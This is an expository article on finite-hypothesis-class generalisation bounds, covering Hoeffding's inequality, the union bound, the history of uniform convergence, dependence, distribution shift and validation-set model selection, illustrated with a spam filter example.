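# Generalisation bounds for finite hypothesis classes: uniform convergence and the square root of log |H| over n

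## Why the error measured on a sample can mislead

A learning procedure picks a prediction rule because the rule makes few errors on the examples in hand, but its users care about the errors it will make on new examples. A generalisation bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that limits the difference between these two error rates. The simplest such bound covers a procedure that picks from a finite list of rules, fixed before anyone looks at the data. It depends on the length of the list, the number of examples, and the accepted probability that the bound fails.

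### The terms, with a spam filter as the example

Suppose a mail provider wants a spam filter. The theory models the source of its mail as a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an email and y is its correct label, spam or genuine. The provider never sees D and does not need to. It has a sample of n labelled emails, say n = 10,000, which the theory assumes are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every email comes from the same D and none affects which others appear. Real mail fits this assumption imperfectly, since a single campaign can send one message to thousands of inboxes within an hour, and spammers change their wording once filters start blocking it.

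A hypothesis is a prediction rule with all its settings fixed. "Mark an email as spam if it contains at least three words from list A" is a hypothesis, and changing three to four gives a different one. The hypothesis class H is the set of hypotheses the procedure could output, and |H| is the number of hypotheses in it. A developer choosing among 50 word lists and 20 thresholds has a class of 1,000 hypotheses.

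Scoring a filter requires a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad one prediction on one email was. The usual loss for classification is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, though a provider that considers losing genuine mail worse than letting spam through could set the loss to 1 for the first mistake and 0.2 for the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, still starts from the same setup of a distribution over pairs, a loss and a hypothesis class.

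Each filter h then has two scores. Its population risk R(h) is the expected loss on a fresh email from D. Its empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss on the n emails in the sample z₁, …, zₙ:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)], where z is a fresh labelled email from D

R̂(h) = (ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)) / n

With the 0-or-1 loss, R(h) is the filter's true error rate and R̂(h) is its error rate on the sample. We can observe only R̂(h). The generalisation gap is R(h) − R̂(h), so a positive gap means the filter looks better on the sample than it is.

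No statement about the gap can hold for every sample, because a sample can be unrepresentative. Ten thousand emails might happen to contain only lottery scams and newsletters. The failure probability δ is the chance, over the draw of the sample, that a stated bound does not hold. If δ is 0.05, a provider that kept drawing new samples of the same size would find the bound false for at most about one sample in twenty. The randomness comes only from which emails happen to arrive. The filters are fixed, so δ is not the probability that a particular filter is bad.

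### One rule fixed in advance, and the best of many

Suppose first that the developer chooses a single filter before seeing any of the sample. Each of its n losses has expectation R(h), so their average does too. This makes the empirical risk an unbiased estimate of the population risk. It varies only a little from sample to sample. For a filter with a true error of 5%, the standard deviation of the measured error on 10,000 emails is about 0.2 percentage points, and the measured error is about as likely to be below the true error as above it.

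Now suppose that the developer runs all 1,000 filters on the sample and keeps the one with the lowest error. This procedure has a name, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is roughly what most machine learning does. The winner's measured error is no longer an unbiased estimate. It is too low on average, and the argument takes two lines. Write ĥ for the winner and h* for the filter in H that is truly best. Since ĥ has the lowest measured error, R̂(ĥ) ≤ R̂(h*) on every sample. The filter h* does not depend on the sample, so the expectation of R̂(h*) is R(h*), and no filter in H has a true error below that. Therefore

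E[R̂(ĥ)] ≤ R(h*) ≤ E[R(ĥ)].

If we choose the filter with the lowest measured error, that error is, on average, no higher than the true error of the best available filter, which is no higher than the chosen filter's true error.

The size of this bias depends on the sample size. Suppose all 1,000 filters have a true error of exactly 5% and make their mistakes independently. On 10,000 emails, the lowest measured error will be about 4.3%, slightly below the true value. On 100 emails, each filter has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, chance of making no mistakes, so about six of the 1,000 will have a measured error of zero.

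Suppose 1,000 fair coins are tossed ten times each. A given coin shows ten heads with probability 1/1,024, about 0.1%. The probability that none of the 1,000 coins does so is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.38, so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. Somebody who saw only that coin's record would think it was rigged, but the expected number of heads in its next ten tosses is still five.

Suppose each of the 1,000 filters labels emails at random, so that a correct label corresponds to a coin landing heads. Every filter then has a true error of 50%, but on a sample of ten emails the lowest error among them is, on average, about 4%. The gap comes entirely from testing 1,000 filters and reporting only the best, since the sample is sound and each filter's error on it is calculated correctly.

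The winner's losses on the sample cannot be treated as n independent draws, so the usual results about averages of such draws do not apply to them. Sutherland (2025), in the University of British Columbia lecture notes *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains that the choice of ĥ depends on the entire sample, so its losses on the first email and on the second are not independent. In the coin example, the winning filter errs half the time on a fresh email but almost never on an email in the sample, because a filter that had erred there would probably not have won.

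### The finite-class bound

The problem goes away if the measured error is close to the true error for every filter in H at once, because it is then close for whichever filter the developer chooses. This property is called uniform convergence. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) opens with the same distinction between a single event and a whole class. Bernoulli's classical theorem says that the frequency of one event approaches its probability as trials accumulate, but many applications require judging a whole class of events from the same sample.

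Suppose each of 1,000 filters has its own margin of error, and each margin fails for 5% of samples. On a typical sample, the margins of around 50 filters could then fail, and a procedure that selects for low measured error will tend to choose one of those filters.

For a finite class, the bound is as follows. Fix H before drawing the sample, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent examples, every h in H satisfies

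|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the true and measured errors of every hypothesis in the class differ by at most the quantity on the right. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each hypothesis and adds up the failure probabilities.

The sample size n is in the denominator under a square root, so halving the allowance takes four times as many examples. The size of the class enters only through its natural logarithm, which grows very slowly. Multiplying the number of filters by 1,000 adds about 6.9 to the numerator, whether the developer started with one filter or with a million. The failure probability δ is inside the same logarithm, so making it much smaller raises the allowance only modestly. With 1,000 filters and 10,000 emails, the allowance is 2.3 percentage points at δ = 0.05 and 3.3 points at δ = one in a million.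 The 2 in front of |H| is there because the bound covers both filters that look better than they are and filters that look worse. For a loss that ranges from a to b instead of from 0 to 1, the right-hand side is multiplied by b − a.

With δ = 0.05, the allowance in percentage points comes to:

| Examples n | 1 hypothesis | 1,000 hypotheses | 1,000,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 23.0 | 29.6 |
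| 1,000 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Going from one filter to a million only roughly doubles the allowance, which makes it possible to search through large classes.

For the 1,000 coins and ten tosses, the formula gives an allowance of 73 percentage points. A perfect record over ten tosses is therefore no evidence that a coin is biased. At 1,000 tosses each, the allowance falls to 7.3 points, so with 95% probability every coin lands heads between 42.7% and 57.3% of the time. The best coin will typically show about 55% heads, so the bound is only somewhat loose here.

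The formula does not include the distribution D, so the guarantee is the same for easy mail and for hard mail. It also does not depend on how the filters work or whether they tend to err on the same emails. Nor does the bound guarantee that H contains a good filter. If every one of the 1,000 is wrong 40% of the time, the theorem implies only that, with high probability, their error rates on the sample will be close to 40%.

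The formula has explicit constants. Sutherland contrasts results of this kind with the law of large numbers, which guarantees that the average loss of a fixed hypothesis eventually converges to its expected loss but gives no bound on the gap between them at, say, 1,000 examples. The finite-class bound holds at every n, although it may be too loose to be useful when n is small.

### Where the bound comes from

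The bound for a single average comes from the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, who in 1963 published inequalities limiting the probability that a sum of independent bounded quantities strays far from its expectation. They had a large influence on probability and statistics, and according to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved them until 1995. In the same years two doctoral students in Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, were working on a method for separating classes of patterns with a hyperplane. They wanted to know why a rule without errors on its training examples should make few errors on new ones. Together with L. Dronfort they found an answer for a finite number N of rules. With high probability, such a rule's error on new data is at most about log N divided by the number of examples. Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman (2015), in *Measures of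 Complexity*, date the publication of this result to 1964 and recount that other researchers criticised it as a very special case, since it needed a finite list and allowed no training errors. The criticism led Vapnik and Chervonenkis to replace the number of rules by the growth function, which counts the different ways in which a class can split a sample of a given size and can stay small even for an infinite class. They had these results in draft by July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, points out that the three-page note of 1968 already justifies uniform convergence by the needs of learning algorithms. The 1971 theorem allows errors on the sample, and it covers finite classes too, because the growth function never exceeds |H|. Its constants are worse, though, and for 1,000 filters, 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05 it yields an allowance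 of 9.5 percentage points, against 2.3 from Hoeffding's inequality.

In the United States, the subject developed again from a different starting point. Judea Pearl's 1978 paper *On the Connection between the Complexity and Credibility of Inferred Models* linked a model's complexity to how far one may trust it. Valiant then brought in computation in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), asking for a polynomial-time algorithm that, whatever the distribution of examples, outputs with high probability a close approximation to the concept it is learning. This requirement was later named "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and Vovk and colleagues note that the Moscow proof of 1964 had already used the idea. Valiant illustrated it with an urn that holds several types of marbles in unknown proportions. For ten types, fewer than 3,000 draws are enough to have seen, with probability above 99%,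 the types that make up all but 1% of the marbles, whatever the proportions. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth connected Valiant's definition to simplicity in *Occam's razor* (1987). Two years later, the same four joined the American and Soviet lines of work in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). They prove in one paragraph that, for a finite class and rules that make no errors on the sample, (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ) examples suffice for a true error of at most ε. They also prove that, under mild technical conditions, a class is learnable from a sample size that does not depend on the distribution if and only if its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, is finite.

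## The proof, and what each assumption does in it

The proof of the finite-class bound is short. It covers a single filter first, then the whole class, and then solves for the gap at a chosen δ.

### One hypothesis: Hoeffding's inequality

Let h be a filter chosen before the sample is drawn, and let X₁, …, Xₙ be its losses on the n emails. These losses are independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expectation R(h), and their average is R̂(h). We need an upper bound on the probability that R̂(h) differs from R(h) by ε or more.

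The proof starts from Markov's inequality: if X is never negative, then P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X]/t for every t > 0. For example, at most a tenth of a population can earn ten or more times the average income, because a larger group would earn more than the whole population's total income. Applying the inequality directly to an error rate gives a weak bound. If a filter's true error is 5%, the chance of measuring 7% or more is at most 5/7, or about 71%, and this bound doesn't improve as the provider collects more emails.

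It works better on a function of the deviation. The squared deviation (R̂(h) − R(h))² has expectation σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single loss, so Markov's inequality gives P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(nε²). This is Chebyshev's inequality. It improves with the sample size, but the probability still falls slowly as ε grows. An exponential grows much faster than a square and therefore gives a much smaller probability for large deviations. For any s > 0, the average exceeds R(h) by ε or more exactly when e^(s(X₁ + … + Xₙ − nR(h))) is at least e^(snε). Markov's inequality then gives

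P(R̂(h) − R(h) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) · E[e^(s(X₁ − R(h)))] · … · E[e^(s(Xₙ − R(h)))].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and because the losses are independent, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations.

Each of these n expectations is at most e^(s²/8). This is Hoeffding's lemma, and it needs only that the loss lies between 0 and 1. The function e^(sx) is convex, so between x = 0 and x = 1 its graph lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints:

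e^(sx) ≤ 1 − x + x·e^s.

Taking expectations, with μ = R(h), gives E[e^(sX)] ≤ 1 − μ + μe^s. The two sides are equal if the loss is always 0 or 1, so such a loss is the worst case for a given mean. Let ψ(s) = ln(1 − μ + μe^s). Then ψ(0) = 0, ψ′(0) = μ, and ψ″(s) = q(1 − q), where q = μe^s/(1 − μ + μe^s). Since q is between 0 and 1, ψ″(s) ≤ 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, ψ(s) ≤ μs + s²/8, and subtracting μs gives the lemma. Ohio State University's *Probabilistic Error Bounds* uses this convexity argument, while Sutherland's *Concentration Inequalities* (2025) reaches the same comparison with a 0-or-1 loss by comparing derivatives.

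With the lemma in place, the probability is at most exp(−snε + ns²/8). This holds for every positive s, so we may choose the s that makes it smallest. The exponent is a parabola in s with its lowest point at s = 4ε, where it equals −4nε² + 2nε² = −2nε². Hence

P(R̂(h) − R(h) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The same argument with 1 − Xᵢ in place of Xᵢ covers a measured error that is too low, which is the case that worries the mail provider. Adding the two probabilities gives Hoeffding's inequality in its two-sided form:

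P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²).

For one filter and 10,000 emails, the probability of a deviation of two percentage points or more is therefore at most 0.07%, and the probability of a deviation of three points or more is at most three in 100 million. Chebyshev's inequality, with the largest possible variance of 1/4, gives weaker bounds of 6.3% and 2.8%.

Sutherland compares the two methods on averages that follow a normal distribution, where the exact answer is known. A margin must be 4.4 standard deviations wide to fail with probability 0.00001. The exponential method gives 4.9 and Chebyshev's inequality gives 316, so the exponential method left little room for improvement on averages of this kind. According to Bentkus, the improvement finally came in 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted factors into two of Hoeffding's theorems.

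### All hypotheses: the union bound

Hoeffding's inequality leaves each filter with a small set of misleading samples, on which its measured error is off by ε or more. The provider has bad luck if its sample is misleading about any of the filters. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, since a sample that is misleading about several filters enters the sum several times but can occur only once. So

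P(some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²).

For 1,000 filters and 10,000 emails, the right-hand side, which bounds the failure probability, is 0.67 at a margin of two percentage points. That is too high to be a useful guarantee. The bound falls to 0.05 at 2.3 points and to 0.00003 at three points. Widening the margin from two points to three makes the bound about 22,000 times smaller.

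The filters need not be independent of each other, because the union bound holds for any events, however they are related (Harvey, 2020, *Machine Learning Theory*). They could hardly be independent, since the developer scores all of them on the same emails and many differ only in a threshold. The proof needs independence only between examples, which it used to turn one expectation into a product of n expectations.

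How the hypotheses are related affects only how loose the bound is. Kakade, in *Empirical Process Theory and Oracle Inequalities*, shows that the union bound is nearly exact for independent events. If their probabilities add up to 5%, the probability that at least one happens is at least 4.875%. If the probabilities still add up to 5% but belong to 1,000 equally likely events that always happen together, that probability is only 0.005%. A class of 1,000 identical filters therefore needs an allowance of only 1.4 points at δ = 0.05, but the formula gives 2.3 because it counts each filter separately. Sutherland makes the same complaint about models with adjustable parameters, where changing one parameter by 0.00001 creates a hypothesis that the union bound counts in full, although its errors are almost the same.

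### Solving for the gap and for the sample size

To find the gap that goes with a chosen failure probability, set 2|H| exp(−2nε²) equal to δ. Taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln(2|H|/δ), and therefore

ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

This is the finite-class bound. Solving the same equation for the sample size instead gives

n = ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²),

rounded up to a whole number of examples.

The bound contains a square root because ε is squared in the exponent. Before s is chosen, the exponent is the sum of a term that falls in proportion to s and one that grows as s². Choosing s to minimise this sum gives a value proportional to ε².

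The logarithm comes from the exponential tail. If we use Chebyshev's inequality in the same union bound instead, the failure probability is at most |H|/(4nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives a gap of √(|H|/(4nδ)), which grows with the square root of |H| itself. With 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the gap is 2.2 points for one filter and 71 points for 1,000. For a million filters it exceeds 100 points, so the bound is vacuous. With the exponential tail, a slightly wider margin reduces each filter's failure probability enough to offset a thousandfold increase in the number of filters.

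The table gives the gap in percentage points for δ = 0.05. The last class has 2³² members, the number of settings of a single 32-bit parameter.

| Class size | ln(2 × size / δ) | Gap at n = 10,000 | Gap at n = 40,000 | Gap at n = 10,000 after squaring the class size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 2³² (about 4.3 billion) | 25.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

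Quadrupling the sample halves every gap. Squaring the size of the class doubles ln |H|, which multiplies the gap by at most √2, and less than twice the data is enough to offset the increase. A developer who goes from a million filters to a million million needs about 17,900 emails instead of 10,000 to keep the gap at 3.0 points.

The class size and the failure probability enter the formula only through the ratio |H|/δ. For the same number of examples, searching through 1,000 filters with a 5% risk of failure therefore gives the same bound as judging one filter with a 0.005% risk. If a developer already requires a very small risk, a larger class loosens the bound only slightly.

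Goel (2025), in *Generalization Bound*, calculates the sample size for a spam filter that looks for a single keyword from a dictionary of 5,000 words. Getting every rule's measured error within five percentage points of its true error, with 95% confidence, requires about 2,440 labelled emails. If each rule looks for a pair of keywords instead, there are about 12.5 million possible rules, and the requirement rises to about 4,000 emails.

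We can also solve the equation for δ when n and ε are known. Dekel and Andrew (2011), in *Finite Hypothesis Classes*, set out all three versions. For Goel's 12.5 million pair rules and a margin of five points, 2,440 emails give an upper limit of about 126 on the failure probability, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. With 4,000 emails, the limit is about 0.05. At a fixed margin, the bound tells us nothing below a certain sample size but is already strong not far above it.

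The exponential tail also bounds the largest gap in the class on average over samples. A derivation from Ohio State University gives an upper bound of √(ln(2e|H|)/(2n)) on its expected value, where e is the base of natural logarithms. For 1,000 filters and 10,000 emails, this is 2.1 percentage points. For any fixed ε, the failure probabilities at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on have a finite sum, so the largest gap converges to zero with probability one as the provider keeps collecting emails.

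### Why texts print different constants

A provider that worries only about filters that look better than they are can leave out half of the proof. The sum over the class is then |H| exp(−2nε²), without the factor of 2, and with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

The one-sided form reduces the allowance only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.2 percentage points with 1,000 filters, 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05. It also doesn't cover the case where a good filter happens to do badly on the sample.

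Some texts have |H| + 1 inside the logarithm. Sutherland gets this number by bounding the deviation in one direction for every hypothesis and in the other direction only for the best one, which makes |H| + 1 events. Sutherland's formula also has 2/n where the finite-class bound has 1/(2n), which doubles the result, because it bounds the excess risk and so must allow for two gaps, one for the chosen hypothesis and one for the best. Goel's bound has a factor B in front, for losses between 0 and B. Research papers often drop the constants. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, begin with the finite case and say only that a sample of order (log M + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for M functions. None of these differences changes how the gap depends on n or |H|, but anyone putting numbers into a formula needs to know which quantity it bounds.

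### What bounded losses are for

Dekel and Andrew suggest picturing the assumptions about the data as restrictions on n people who each write down a number and all want the average to be far from its expected value. If each person must choose within a fixed range, no one person can move the average much, and if they cannot confer, their efforts will mostly cancel out.

The proof uses the fixed range in Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the exponential function by a straight line between two endpoints. For a loss between a and b, the bound in the lemma is e^(s²(b − a)²/8) and the tail bound becomes 2exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²), so the gap gains a factor of b − a. If a lost genuine email costs the provider €5 and a delivered spam email costs ten cents, the loss lies between €0 and €5, and the allowance of 2.3 percentage points becomes about 12 cents per email.

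When the loss has a wide range, the bound still holds but can be too loose to be useful. Suppose that one email in a million is an order worth €1,000,000, and that a filter loses all such orders but makes no other mistakes. The filter costs the provider an average of €1 per email. A sample of 10,000 emails has a 99% chance of containing no such order, in which case the measured loss is zero. With a range of €1,000,000, the bound for this one filter allows a gap of about €13,600 per email between the measured loss and the true average loss.

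If the loss has no upper limit, no formula in n, |H| and δ alone can bound the gap between the expected loss and the average loss on the sample. For any sample size n, consider a loss that equals 100n with probability 1/(100n) and is otherwise zero. Its expected value is 1, but about 99% of samples contain only zeros. Multiplying the loss by a thousand makes the gap a thousand times larger on those samples, which still contain only zeros.

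Some unbounded losses are still manageable, because large values are rare enough. The proof used the range only to show that E[e^(s(X − μ))] is at most e^(s²/8), so it also works for any loss that satisfies a similar inequality. A random quantity X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

E[e^(s(X − μ))] ≤ e^(s²σ²/2) for every real s.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, and Hoeffding's lemma says that a loss between a and b satisfies it with σ = (b − a)/2. If the loss of every hypothesis in H is sub-Gaussian with the same σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ all the gaps are at most

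σ √( 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / n ).

Putting in σ = 1/2 gives back the bound for losses between 0 and 1.

Suppose 1,000 models estimate the weight of parcels, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 2 kg. These errors are unbounded but sub-Gaussian with σ = 2 kg, and with 10,000 parcels and δ = 0.05 the allowance is about 90 grams. The squared errors are not sub-Gaussian, because squaring makes large values so common that E[e^(sX)] is infinite once s is large enough. We also have to know σ in advance, since a sample without large losses does not prove that they cannot occur.

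A finite variance is a much weaker condition. Sutherland's example is a quantity that is zero with probability 1 − δ and otherwise equals plus or minus 1/√δ with equal probability. Its variance is 1 for every δ, but with δ = 0.0001 it has a one in 10,000 chance of lying 100 standard deviations from its mean. Chebyshev's inequality is exact for this quantity, so the variance alone cannot give a better bound. For the losses of a large class, the same inequality gives a bound on the gap that grows with √|H| rather than √(log |H|).

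### What independent examples are for

The proof uses independence to replace the expectation of a product with a product of expectations, so each of the n factors contributes to the exponent. By contrast, Dekel and Andrew point out that if all the losses in a sample are copies of the first, their average has the same variance as a single loss, however many copies there are.

In practice, the copies come in groups. Suppose the 10,000 emails in the provider's sample are 100 different messages, each sent to 100 inboxes. A filter makes the same decision on every copy, so its measured error is an average over 100 independent messages. With 1,000 filters and δ = 0.05, the correct allowance is 23 percentage points, but putting n = 10,000 into the formula gives 2.3. In general, groups of k identical examples reduce the effective sample size from n to n/k.

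An inequality that Svante Janson published in 2004 extends this to examples that are related without being identical. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, describe it with a graph. Draw a point for each example and a line between any two that may depend on each other, and then colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. The examples of one colour are independent, so Hoeffding's lemma applies to their sum. A convexity argument combines the sums for the different colours, even though these sums may depend on each other. If χ colours are enough, the tail is

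P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²/χ),

and the effective sample size is n/χ. Janson's version is slightly sharper, because it lets a point divide its weight among several colours. Five examples in a ring, each depending on its two neighbours, need three colours in the ordinary way but only 2.5 in the divided way. The least number of colours in this second sense is the fractional chromatic number.

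The group of 100 copies needs 100 colours, which again gives an effective sample size of 100. For less regular data, Zhang and Amini note that the number of colours is at most one more than the largest number of lines at any point. If no email depends on more than nine others, ten colours are enough, so 10,000 emails have an effective sample size of at least 1,000. If the provider doesn't know which emails are related, it has to join every pair, and the effective sample size is one.

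These figures can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a logging fault copied one email 100 times and the other 9,900 emails are independent. The colouring still needs 100 colours, so the effective size is 100. If we instead treat the 100 copies as one loss with 100 times the weight, the general form of Hoeffding's inequality, which allows each term its own range, gives an effective size of about 5,000. *Learning from networked examples* also objects to colouring on these grounds.

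Colouring gives an effective size of 1 for one family of data sets in this 2014 paper, although the true effective size can be n/2. A colouring only represents which examples depend on each other, not how they depend on each other.

Examples collected over time often have no clear groups, and each depends a little on those just before it, as neighbouring words in a text do. Theorists describe such data with mixing coefficients, which measure how quickly the dependence fades. Zhang and Amini consider these coefficients hard to estimate in practice and think it is often easier to tell whether two examples are related at all. Hoeffding's inequality still holds under some kinds of dependence, such as when the provider draws its sample without replacement from a fixed archive to estimate the error on the whole archive.

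### What a single distribution is for

Hoeffding's inequality allows independent examples to come from different distributions. If the provider's emails are independent but span twelve months in which spam changed a good deal, a filter's measured error will still be close to its expected error averaged over the emails' own distributions. But the provider wants to know the filter's error on next month's mail, and the proof bounds that only if R(h), the expected loss on a fresh email, is also the expected loss on each email in the sample.

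How wrong the result can be depends on how much the mail has changed. Let D be the distribution behind the sample and D′ the distribution of the new mail, both over emails with their labels. The total variation distance TV(D, D′) is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For a loss between 0 and 1, every hypothesis satisfies

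|R′(h) − R(h)| ≤ TV(D, D′),

where R′(h) is the expected loss under D′.

*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (Xu, 2020) includes a short proof. The difference between the two risks is the sum, over all possible labelled emails, of the loss times the change in probability. The changes in probability add up to zero, so subtracting 1/2 from every loss leaves the sum unchanged. Each loss is then between −1/2 and 1/2, so the sum is at most half the total of the absolute changes, which is an equivalent definition of the total variation distance. For a loss between a and b, the bound is b − a times as large.

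Suppose that a new campaign makes up 10% of next month's mail, that nothing like it occurs in the old mail, and that the rest is unchanged. The total variation distance is 0.1. A filter with a true error of 5% on the old mail that lets the whole campaign through will have an error of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5% on the new mail. Combining the two results, with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

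R′(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ) + TV(D, D′).

More emails from D shrink the second term towards zero but do not change the third. With a million old emails instead of 10,000, the allowance for 1,000 filters falls from 2.3 points to 0.2, but the filter in the example still does 9.5 points worse on the new mail than on the old.

The distance between the two distributions gives the worst-case change in error, and many changes in the data do less damage. Mohri's *Domain Adaptation* gives an example of a hypothesis that is wrong on only one input, *a*. Its error under each distribution is the probability of *a*, so the two error rates differ only by the change in that probability, even if everything else about the data has changed. A filter that fails only on emails in Welsh will keep its error rate as long as the share of Welsh mail stays the same.

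The distance is also hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that a provider has trained on its current users' mail and wants to give to a new user. They point out that nobody can estimate the total variation distance accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions, and that it includes many events that have no bearing on the filters in H. They propose a smaller distance that considers only the sets of emails on which two hypotheses in H disagree. If H has finite VC dimension, the provider can estimate this distance from unlabelled mail. A related distance uses the sets that single hypotheses mark as spam. The provider can gauge it by training a classifier from H to tell the new user's mail from the old users' mail; the worse the classifier does, the smaller the distance.

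The provider can use unlabelled mail to detect changes in what arrives, but not changes in what people want. Ben-David and colleagues therefore add another term to their bound, the lowest total error that a single hypothesis in H can achieve on the two kinds of mail. If the old users signed up for newsletters that the new user considers spam, the emails may look the same, and the provider will find out only when the new user starts to label them.

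## Using the bound to choose a model and to judge the choice

Suppose the provider has run ERM on its sample to choose a filter. In *A framework for supervised learning* (2024), Bloch, Davenport and Romberg ask whether such a filter's measured error is a good estimate of its true error and, separately, whether its true error is close to the lowest in H. We can use the finite-class bound to answer both questions.

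### Why the bound covers a filter picked from the sample

Hoeffding's inequality and the finite-class bound are easy to confuse, because both hold for every h in H. The difference is whether "for every h" stands outside the probability or inside it:

Hoeffding's inequality: for every h in H, P( |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Finite-class bound: P( for every h in H, |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With Hoeffding's inequality alone, we don't know which samples are misleading about which filter. Nagarajan (2021) points out in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that, in the worst case, every sample could be misleading about the filter that the procedure picks using that sample.

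Suppose there are a million possible emails, all equally likely, and H contains one filter for every set of 100 emails. Each filter labels its own 100 emails correctly and all others wrongly, so its true error is 99.99%. For any one filter, about 99% of samples of 100 emails contain none of its own 100, and its measured error on those samples is 100%, very close to its true error. But for every possible sample, some filter in H labels all of it correctly. ERM picks that filter, which has a measured error of zero and a true error of 99.99%. H has about 10⁴⁴² members, so the finite-class bound allows a gap of 226 percentage points. The bound is vacuous here, and rightly so, because the actual gap is 99.99 points.

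A non-vacuous bound excludes this case with probability at least 1 − δ, so the provider may look at the sample first and then pick a filter from H by any method.

### How far the chosen filter can be from the best one

Take a sample on which every gap is at most ε = √(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2n)). Let ĥ be the filter with the lowest measured error and h* the filter with the lowest true error. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε.

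The outer steps apply the bound to ĥ and to h*. The middle step holds because no filter has a lower measured error than ĥ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most 2ε. Dekel and Andrew remark that the argument uses only the fact that some bound holds for all of H at once, not that H is finite.

Keeping the excess risk within a given margin takes four times as many examples as keeping the gaps within it, because the guarantee is 2ε instead of ε. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the sample size as 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², where ε is now the permitted excess risk. If the search stops early, at a filter whose measured error is τ above the lowest, the middle step adds τ and the guarantee becomes 2ε + τ, where ε is again the bound on the gaps. *Model Selection* (Zhang, 2019) calls τ the optimisation error.

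The chain does not need the full two-sided bound. It is enough to rule out the |H| + 1 one-sided events that Sutherland counts, because h* is the only filter that must not look much worse than it is. Setting (|H| + 1) exp(−2nε²) equal to δ, solving for ε and doubling it gives

R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≤ √( 2 ln((|H| + 1)/δ) / n ).

We could drop one more event from the union bound, because the excess risk is zero when ĥ is h*, but the saving is too small to matter. Larger improvements, where the excess risk shrinks faster than 1/√n, need assumptions about the data.

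### Comparing 20 trained models on a validation set

Suppose the provider has trained 20 models and compares them on 5,000 labelled emails that it kept out of training, its validation set. With δ = 0.05,

ε = √( ln(2 × 20/0.05) / (2 × 5,000) ) = √( 6.68 / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.026.

With 95% probability, all 20 models have true errors within about 2.6 percentage points of their validation errors, and the model with the lowest validation error is at most about 5.2 points worse than the best of the 20. Sutherland's version reduces this to 4.9 points. If the selected model has a validation error of 6%, its true error lies between 3.4% and 8.6%. If the next-best model has a validation error of 7%, the bound does not show which of the two has the lower true error.

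The calculation uses |H| = 20 even if each model has a hundred million parameters, because training has already set those parameters and the comparison can return only 20 rules. The union bound adds one failure probability for each rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David observe that the 20 models are independent of the validation emails. The proof requires nothing more, so the models can depend on the training emails. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Model selection and structural risk minimization*, adds the condition that all the models exist before anyone scores them, because designing new ones in response to the scores breaks the independence.

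H is much larger for the training set than for the validation set, where a network counts as one of 20 models. Training could have ended at any setting of the network's parameters, so every setting is a member of H. Sutherland applies the bound to a 100-megabyte network, or 800 million bits, which makes ln |H| about 554 million. Guaranteeing an excess risk of at most 20 points, with a probability of only 50%, would take about 28 billion training examples.

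A single model measured on 5,000 fresh emails has an allowance of 1.9 points, so comparing 20 models adds only 0.7 points to the allowance. The winner's validation error is still lower on average than its true error, because the winner was chosen for its low validation error. Practitioners therefore often keep a third set of examples, the test set, and measure only the winner on it.

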